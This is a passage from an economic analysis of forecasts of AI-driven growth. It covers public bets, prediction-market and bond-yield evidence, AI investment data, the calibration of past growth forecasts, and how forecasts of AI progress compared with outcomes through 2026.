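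The risk of non-payment further raises the break-even probability for the fast-growth side. Ho could owe $200,000, and nobody has put the stakes in escrow, so the winners must rely on the losers' honour and reputation. The table shows the break-even probability under different assumptions.

| Value of a dollar in a boom | Chance that the losers pay | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as now | 100% | 20% |
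| Same as now | 75% | 25% |
| Half | 100% | 33% |
| Half | 75% | 40% |
| Double | 100% | 11% |

Valuing a dollar won at 50 cents is probably too low for the average American. The bet settles as soon as one calendar quarter qualifies, when people might be only 25 percent richer than in 2026. If a dollar's value falls in proportion to income, it would be worth 80 cents, and the break-even probability would be about 24 percent. The 50-cent value would suit someone whose AI shares had doubled their wealth. The last row fits someone who expects to lose their job to AI, because winning the bet would work like insurance.

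MacAskill's case is different again, because Moll would pay the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity. The money's value to MacAskill depends on how much good such a charity could do with it once a boom had begun. The charity could do very little with it if AI companies were already funding the work generously, or a great deal if the dangers had become urgent.

The bet shows that a few well-informed people disagree about whether the probability is above or below roughly 20 to 40 percent. It doesn't show what most informed people think, because anyone who found the odds unattractive didn't take part. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), an economist known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit" judged both sides to be sincere and agreed with Moll.

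### Bets on world growth by 2043

Matthew Barnett wins his bet with Ted Sanders if, in some year before 2043, the world's real output or its energy consumption exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak. The energy clause would help him if official GDP failed to capture a boom. Barnett then made a similar bet, without the energy clause, with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both bets.

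Both bets again have odds of 4 to 1. Sanders risks $4,000 to win $1,000, and Caplan risks $2,000 to win $500. Each stake is the amount of a US share index that the sum would have bought in July 2023. Caplan explains that $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. If share prices rise as fast as people's wealth, the larger payout makes up for the lower value of each dollar, and the break-even probability stays near 20 percent. Stakes in shares therefore work better in a boom than the inflation-adjusted stakes of the 2026 bet, as long as share prices do rise.

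The Sanders bet also shows how little we can learn about one person's beliefs from betting odds. Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer had put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 percent. If Sanders gave Barnett the same chance of winning, he could have offered odds of up to 249 to 1 without expecting a loss.

Caplan bet against Barnett mainly because he expects resources, distribution and especially politics to limit growth. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade. But Barnett needs growth of only 30 percent to win, so Caplan is objecting to a much stronger claim than the one he bet against.

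### The bet that Brynjolfsson is winning

Economist Erik Brynjolfsson bet fellow economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth outside farming would average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a friend and business partner of Brynjolfsson's, Gordon thought this was too high because growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s.

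Brynjolfsson is comfortably ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. It also revises growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 from 2.1 percent to 2.4 percent. Revisions like this are why it is useful for a bet to have a clause covering close calls. Brynjolfsson will win if productivity grows by about 0.8 percent a year until the end of 2029, so even a return to Gordon's 1.1 percent would be enough.

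In August, 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning his bet. That now looks too low, though he could still lose if there is a deep recession or a large downward revision to the data.

A win for Brynjolfsson would be weak evidence for a high-growth scenario, because the bet's threshold of 1.8 percent is below the average of 2.2 percent since 1947, and it wouldn't prove that AI was responsible. Brynjolfsson estimated productivity growth of about 2.7 percent for 2025 and saw signs that earlier investment in AI was paying off. But according to Fortune (2026), he cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

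### Why a prediction-market price can be too high

A prediction market lets many people bet on whether growth will pass a threshold, and publishes a price that changes daily. For a distant date, though, the price can be well above the probability that most traders would assign. Suppose one contract pays $1 in seven years if there has been a boom, and another pays $1 if there has not. If government bonds pay 4 percent a year, 76 cents in bonds will grow to $1 by then. Even a trader who is certain there will be no boom should therefore pay no more than 76 cents for the second contract.

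A few believers could then keep the price of the boom contract at 24 cents, because sceptics would earn no more by betting against them than by buying bonds. Platforms can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes. The August bet avoids it because nobody has to lock up money. A price is also more informative when traders have staked large sums, since one enthusiast can move a market where only a few thousand dollars change hands.

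### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Government bonds involve far more money than any of these bets. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in 2040 have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Fewer people lend, so borrowers must offer higher rates.

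An expected catastrophe has the same effect, since people who think humanity may not survive also have little reason to save. High rates could therefore mean that investors expected a boom, a disaster or some of each. In the simplest model, the relationship is

r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. The term ρ measures impatience, including any risk of extinction, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent, far above anything in modern American experience.

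Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth may raise profits, but it also brings higher interest rates, which make future profits worth less today. Extinction would make shares worthless. The company that builds transformative AI might be privately owned, or a government might take its profits.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using forecasts for up to 89 countries. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point, though the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point. This response is weaker than in the worked example, but it would still put the real rate at about 16 percent if people expected 30 percent growth. Growth expectations explained only a small part of the movement in rates, so a modest rise in rates is poor evidence of faster growth.

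### What do today's rates rule out?

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that the 30-year US real interest rate was 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. He concluded that investors were not confidently predicting growth of 30 percent, or even 10 percent, in the next couple of decades. He thought it would be hard to detect whether they expected growth to rise to 5 percent, because long-term rates had already risen by 3 to 4 percentage points since the pandemic, probably owing to inflation and monetary policy.

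The rate of 31 percent applies only if investors are sure of the boom. Suppose instead they see a 20 percent chance that, 30 years from now, everyone will be so rich that an extra $100 hardly matters. A bond that pays $100 then is worth about 20 percent less to them today, much as if it had a 20 percent chance of paying nothing. That lower price adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the annual yield because it is spread over 30 years. The table gives the increase for other probabilities.

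| Chance that money has lost nearly all its value by the payment date | Added to the 10-year real yield | Added to the 30-year real yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | about 7 points | 2.3 points |

A 30-year rate of 2.75 percent would fit a 20 percent chance of such a boom if the rate would have been 2 percent without AI, but a zero chance if it would have been 2.75 percent anyway. Nobody can observe what the rate would have been without AI, so the bond market is good evidence against a near-certain boom or near-certain extinction, but weak evidence against a 10 or 20 percent chance of either.

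### Could AI lower interest rates?

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, they explained low interest rates by saying that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Economists have since developed a third possibility, that investors could expect rapid growth without pushing rates up.

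Part of the reason is risk. People save more when the future is uncertain, so the formula needs another term:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Here Var is the variance of growth. If ρ is 1 percent, σ is 1 and expected growth is 5 percent, the real rate is 6 percent when growth is certain and 4 percent when growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Inequality could have a larger effect. Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In such a model, the gains can go mainly to people who own risky assets, while those who rely on wages and safe bonds save more because they fear becoming poorer. Chow and colleagues showed that unequal income risks need not weaken the link between growth and rates, but only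 if those risks don't change with total output, and automating most human work would probably change both the risks and output.

The formula also assumes that people value extra spending less as they get richer. That might not hold if AI keeps inventing things people badly want, or if people care mainly about being better off than their neighbours. Expected growth would then not change interest rates, though expected extinction would still raise them.

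### How yields moved when companies released new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for more direct evidence in how the bond market reacted to AI news. They studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts instead that good news about AI should raise yields.

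To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. For the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was about 4 percent, after allowing for the many bonds they tested. For a period twice as long, it was 13 percent, which is not strong evidence.

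They then divided the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast date moved closer, but showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved further away. For the first group, the probability of a change that large arising by chance was 0.7 percent in the shorter window and 4 percent in the longer one.

Under a standard model, the falls imply that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points for all 30 together. That total is hard to believe because it exceeds the average annual growth of US GDP per person since 2007. The releases could instead have reduced investors' fear of a catastrophe, or their hopes of an economy in which nothing is scarce. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and consider other explanations,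 including Maresca's.

Kung, Lustig and Paron address the same puzzle in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept lower yields. But the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which is evidence against their explanation.

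Another finding supports an explanation based on who gains from AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that yields fell after releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download. If investors cared only about total growth, yields should have moved in the same direction after both kinds of release.

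The results are only suggestive. More than half of the release dates fall in 2025, so many of the periods studied overlap, and one earlier release came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Dropping certain combinations of two or three dates makes the results statistically insignificant. Nvidia's share price also moved little around the releases, which is odd if they carried important news about AI. Still, if good AI news can lower yields, as the study suggests, low yields don't show that investors expect slow growth.

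### What growth would justify the spending on AI?

Companies also reveal their expectations through investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how productive AI would have to become to justify this investment. The paper assumes that companies keep investing until the last dollar just earns its cost, and estimates that investment will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. Productivity in the AI sector would then have to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

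That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030, or a little over one point a year. This gain is many times Acemoglu's estimate, but it would lift growth to just above 3 percent, far short of explosive growth. Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps of the same size, which could bring the total gain by 2030 to as much as 58 points. They assume a 50 percent chance of a jump in each of two years to represent extreme uncertainty, so the 58 points are a scenario, not a figure investors have endorsed.

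Their model also supports the doubts about interest rates. Expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, but the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the outcome is so uncertain. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

The estimate of 2.7 measures what would make the spending worthwhile, so it is only as reliable as the companies' judgment. They may be investing partly because each fears falling behind the others, and could therefore keep spending even if they expected poor returns on average. Telecommunications companies' spending peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s, and many of them later failed. The five companies' forecast spending for 2026, some of it outside the United States, equals 2.4 percent of US GDP. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify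 Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that if productivity falls short, the spending could be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

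## How well calibrated have growth forecasts been in the past?

Economists have published forecasts of ordinary growth for more than fifty years. No one can yet check the accuracy of forecasts of an AI boom, but this record shows how far to trust the ranges economists put around their estimates and how quickly they notice a lasting change in growth.

### How often were forecasters right?

In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, participants give a best estimate and also divide 100 percent among ranges of possible outcomes, such as growth between 2 and 3 percent. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore used the survey to test for overprecision, which means being too sure that an estimate is close to the truth. On average, the forecasters were 53 percent confident in their predictions but were right only 23 percent of the time. If their errors follow a bell curve,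 the true spread of outcomes was about two and a half times as wide as the forecasters thought.

Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed studied the same survey from 1982 to 2022. His analysis, published on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that forecasters judge their own uncertainty well for the next few quarters but not beyond a year. At the longer horizons, they also fail to widen their ranges when the future becomes harder to predict. According to Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?*, actual errors in the longer-range forecasts of growth and inflation were two to four times as large as the forecasters' stated uncertainty. For forecasts less than three months ahead, they typically expected larger errors than they made.

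One explanation is that forecasters trust their private information too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) reached this conclusion in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* by separating the part of each forecast revision due to public news from the rest.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with economic forecasts, uses its past errors to estimate how uncertain its forecasts are. CBO (2015) reported that its forecasts of average annual real GDP growth since the early 1980s had a root mean square error of 1.4 percentage points over two years and 1.2 points over five years. This measure gives large misses extra weight. By that standard, when CBO forecasts 2 percent annual growth over five years, the outcome should fall between about 0.8 and 3.2 percent two times in three.

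CBO (2002) found that the errors in its two-year forecasts from 1982 to 2000 were similar to those of the White House and of the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. CBO (2019) found that all three typically made their large overestimates at the same times. If 50 forecasters agree on 2 percent growth, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent.

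### The boom that forecasters missed

The most useful test case for AI is the last time a new technology clearly raised American growth. Output per hour outside farming grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to around 1995. Growth then rose to about 3 percent a year, largely because of computers, and stayed near that rate until about 2004.

At the start of 1996, official and private forecasters expected GDP to grow by 2 to 2.5 percent a year for the rest of the decade. It grew by more than 4 percent a year. They were off by about two points a year for five years, much more than CBO's typical error.

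They were also slow to recognise the change once it had begun. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected as early as 1996 that official statistics were missing a rise in productivity. But most estimates of long-run productivity growth stayed below 2 percent until about 1999 and reached about 2.5 percent only around 2001. So forecasters took roughly four years to recognise the change, almost half the time the faster growth lasted.

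*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) explains that forecasters can be slow to recognize lasting shifts in productivity growth because these are hard to distinguish from temporary swings as they happen. A simple updating rule, which treats each new figure as a mixture of lasting change and temporary variation, describes how economists revised their long-run forecasts both in the 1970s, when growth slowed, and in the 1990s. Suppose a forecaster closes a fifth of the gap between her estimate and the latest growth rate each year. If growth jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent and stays there, her estimate after four years is only 2.4 percent.

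The figures available at the time made this harder, because statisticians later revised them. In 1999, for example, they began to count software as investment, which raised measured growth in earlier years as well. Edge and colleagues therefore applied their rule to the data as economists first saw them, not the revised versions.

The forecasters' slowness was partly reasonable, because most swings in productivity fade. Anyone who had announced a new era after every good year would have been wrong far more often. But their slowness also means that an economist's forecast of 2 percent growth is weak evidence against a moderate boom that has already started.

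### The slowdown they missed next

The faster trend ended soon after forecasters accepted it. In January 2001, CBO expected GDP to grow by about 3 percent a year over the coming decade, but it grew by less than 2 percent a year. The 2008 financial crisis explains much of that miss, but productivity growth had already slowed about four years earlier.

Many economists thought the surge was permanent. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites research supporting that view from as late as 2007, about three years after the slowdown began. Within a few years, pessimism about long-run growth had become common. The paper infers that the underlying growth rate changes often, is hard to identify as it happens, or both. In its model, people's beliefs about long-run growth can differ from the actual rate, so they can keep planning for a boom after it has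 ended.

The two errors had opposite signs, but both arose because forecasters expected the recent past to continue. Forecasts of AI-driven growth could likewise be too low for the first years of a boom and too high for the years after it. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists who expected a surge to be over by the late 2040s at least allowed for the second possibility.

The 1990s are a poor guide to how long it would take to recognise explosive growth, because the change then was only about 1.5 percentage points a year. A jump to 10 percent growth would stand out much sooner.

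### How wide are the ranges for this century?

Climate economists need growth forecasts that cover a century or more, because richer economies emit more carbon and have more to lose from climate change. They have therefore thought harder than most about how uncertain such forecasts are.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared a survey of experts with a statistical projection. Their main estimate is that world GDP per person will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth one standard deviation below that estimate would make people about 2.4 times as rich in 2100 as in 2010, and one standard deviation above would make them 17 times as rich. They note that this is substantially more uncertainty than earlier forecasts implied.

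A spread of 1.1 points is large for a 90-year average. If growth varied by 2 points from year to year around a fixed trend, good and bad years would mostly cancel, and the average over 90 years would have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The spread stays wide if the trend itself can drift. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, Müller and Watson (2016) developed a method that allows for such drift and used it to calculate ranges for US growth over the next 10 to 75 years.

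Müller, Watson and James Stock later modelled 113 countries jointly, using data from 1900 to 2017. Combining countries narrowed the ranges, but uncertainty about growth over the next hundred years remained very wide. Their model became an input to the growth projections in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. Those projections replaced five older scenarios, which critics had said did not cover the true uncertainty about GDP.

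Other statistical ranges are much narrower. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* describes a projection from models that had performed best on past data. The projection puts long-run US GDP growth at 1.5 percent, with a 68 percent chance that growth falls between 0.7 and 2.3 percent. On a bell curve with that spread, the chance of growth above 5 percent is about six in a million.

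Few people would accept odds that extreme, which come mostly from the shape of the curve. The table therefore shows the wider ranges under both a bell curve and a fat-tailed curve. The fat-tailed curve is a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. It has the same standard deviation as the bell curve but makes extreme outcomes more likely.

| Range | Above 5%, bell curve | Above 5%, fat tails | Above 10%, bell curve | Above 10%, fat tails |
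| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US GDP over five years: forecast of 2%, with CBO's past error of 1.2 points | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1 in 76 billion | 1 in 2,800 |
| World GDP per person, 2010–2100: 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1 in 3 trillion | 1 in 3,800 |

The choice of curve fitted to past growth changes the estimated probability of growth above 5 percent by a factor of two or three, and that of growth above 10 percent by a factor of tens of millions or more. A century of data contains too few extreme cases to show which curve is right, so past growth can support a rough probability for growth above 5 percent but can hardly support one for growth above 10 percent.

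The second row also covers a far more demanding event than most AI forecasts do. Growth of 5 percent a year for 90 years would make the world about 80 times as rich. A long-run range can look cautious and still allow for a decade of very fast growth. For example, if GDP per person grew by 10 percent a year for one decade and by 2.1 percent a year for the other eight, the average for the whole period would be about 3 percent, less than one standard deviation above Christensen and colleagues' median.

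The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues put the chance of US growth above 10 percent in the late 2040s at 0.9 percent, about 25 times the chance implied by a fat-tailed distribution of CBO's errors. Their estimate is evidently far from the historical record, so nearly all of it depends on what they think AI will do.

### What a million resolved questions show

Forecasting platforms have a much larger record, though not on long-run growth. In October 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study by Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, which first appeared as *The knowability of the future*. They analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subjects. The forecasts' horizons ranged from a few hours to several years.

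*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes an abstract reporting that, overall, events given a p percent probability happened about p percent of the time. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) adds that the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate as the date approached, mainly because participants got better at telling events that would happen from those that would not.

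The platforms made consistent errors on some subjects that the averages don't show. Their probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for events connected with elections. The bias on conflict is a reason to lower the platforms' odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before using them in a growth forecast. The bias on technology suggests similar caution about bets on an AI boom, but it is an average over many kinds of technology and may not hold for AI.

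In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analyzed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and also found that calibration varies. On Kalshi, most of the variation came from the subject, the time remaining, the interaction between those two, and the size of the trade. So a trader can't assume that a price of 70 cents means a 70 percent chance in every market.

Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* to relying on calibration, because well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Decker compared Brier scores instead and found that prediction markets consistently scored better than every other kind of forecast tested except sports-betting markets.

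He then asked whether more money makes prices more accurate. Traders who win a bet tend to put the winnings into the kinds of market they already use, so lucky wins send extra money to some markets and not others. In the short run, this extra money did not change prices or accuracy. Larger stakes may still attract better forecasters over time, but a large sum in a market on AI growth would not by itself make the price trustworthy.

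### What carries over to an AI boom?

Forecasters who are overconfident about growth two years ahead are probably overconfident about growth twenty years ahead too, but correcting for this takes more than widening every range. Suppose an economist expects 2.5 percent growth over a five-year period and sees a one in ten chance of more than 4 percent. If her forecast follows a bell curve, she gives growth above 5 percent a 1.6 percent chance. Doubling the width of her range raises that to 14 percent, but it also implies a 14 percent chance that the economy will shrink over the five years, which has not happened in the United States since the 1940s. If she has good reasons to doubt such a slump, she should widen only the upper side of her range, and she can't tell from past errors how far to widen it.

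The platforms' good calibration carries over less well to long-range growth forecasts, because ten years of data can't include a resolved question that looked twenty years ahead. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* also points out that most trading is on sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. Questions on these topics resolve often, so traders learn from their mistakes, but a trader in a market on growth in the 2040s would wait decades to see a result.

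A few small rich countries have reported growth above the thresholds, but for reasons that would not apply to an AI boom in a large economy. Ireland's GDP rose by about 25 percent in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved valuable assets there on paper. Guyana's GDP has grown by more than 30 percent in several recent years because foreign companies began pumping its oil. No large economy at the technological frontier has sustained 10 percent growth in peacetime, except while recovering from a depression.

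The historical record can't settle the main disagreement, which is how likely very fast growth would be if AI could do most human work. One forecaster might put the chance of growth above 10 percent in that case at 1 percent, and another might put it at 50 percent. The two could still have made identical forecasts for every year since 1950, and earned identical Brier scores, because AI couldn't do most human work in any of those years.

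## How have forecasts of AI progress and AI-driven growth done so far?

Many shorter-range forecasts of AI and its effect on growth can already be checked. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly and earn less money than it did. Most also expected AI to have little effect on GDP by 2026, and so far they have been right.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts with what happened. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

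In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

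The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Its AI agents had found the solution.

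Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. At steady progress, a model whose score rose from 2 to 4 percent will later go from 10 to 20 percent, rather than from 10 to 12, in about the same time.

Todd reviewed forecasts he knew well, many of them his own, instead of drawing a sample. The result favors his own view, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But many of the forecasts come from a standing panel whose members all answered the same questions, which limits how selective he could be.

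### A survey that got the benchmarks right

Forecasters who follow AI closely were more accurate about benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
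| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

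The survey's organisers recruited mostly through X and a newsletter about AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This group expected AI to score 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd, who forecast more than half a year later, expected a lower score for the end of 2026. Whether forecasts were too low therefore depends a good deal on which forecasters one asks. Some respondents may also have had an easier task, because OpenAI announced a model that scored 24 percent on FrontierMath soon after the survey opened.

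Even these enthusiasts predicted only about half of the actual revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date; revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But respondents also underestimated growth. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey but still forecast only $17 billion. She then predicted $110 billion for December 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with a 20 percent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 percent chance of more than $300 billion. That forecast can be checked on 31 December. Her median will probably be too low again, since two of the three companies had almost reached it by July, but the result should fall between $60 billion and $300 billion.

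### The 2022 tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI beat expectations on all four AI benchmarks it highlights. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
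| MATH: competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY: understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four events happened, so these probabilities give the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the specialists 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. But the four results are close to a single surprise, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. The Olympiad question also asked what year AI would win gold, so the institute could score it in 2025 only because AI had already won. If AI had progressed more slowly than people expected, the question would still be open and would not count as a miss.

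Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists. Superforecasters expected slower progress than specialists did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

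### Why some lists show the opposite

Lists of famous predictions make forecasters look too optimistic about AI. The blogger jessicata collects these predictions every year and found that most of the ones about 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. The blogger points out that this is likely because people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make predictions that others notice.

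Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong can also hide how large the errors were. One person on the list gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That counts as a miss, although OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than nine months after the deadline. The median AI researcher's forecast was off by almost three decades.

Panels that answer every question give a fairer sample of people, but their questions do not represent the range of work AI has to do in an economy. Organisers prefer benchmarks because a computer can grade them, which also makes such tasks the easiest for AI companies to train on. Far fewer of the scored questions concern robots, hospitals or building sites, so the record mostly covers work where fast progress was most likely.

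### The American economy in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Gross domestic income, which should match GDP but comes from data on wages and profits, grew 4.4 percent. The close match makes a large error in either figure less likely.

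Growth estimates for a single quarter can change a lot when they are revised. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first reported 3.4 percent for the third quarter. It put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), then raised it to 2.2 percent in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Over the four quarters to September 2026, growth averaged about 2.2 percent, close to the recent norm.

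Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). Over the year it rose by 2.4 percent, revised up from a first estimate of 2.1 percent. For anyone looking for signs of AI, the figures are encouraging or discouraging depending on the part of the economy, since output per hour rose by 5.0 percent over the year in nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

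### How much growth came from AI investment?

AI can raise GDP first through spending on data centres, and later by making workers more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP.

Much of that money buys foreign equipment. If an American company imports a $10,000 server, statisticians add $10,000 to investment and subtract $10,000 for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI-related imports subtracted.

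The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if data-centre spending had followed its earlier trend instead of booming. He assumed that three quarters of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad. He estimated that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households spend more, brings the total to 0.6 percent. The boom began in mid-2024, so this amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

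In Furman's simulation, extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which discourages building in other sectors. Excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment, private investment has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Furman warns that his simulation is one model and not the definitive answer.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates a much larger effect, attributing about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth to AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). An estimate can be that high if it counts the spending without subtracting imports. Furman's approach is better for measuring how much bigger AI has made the American economy.

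### How much came from using AI?

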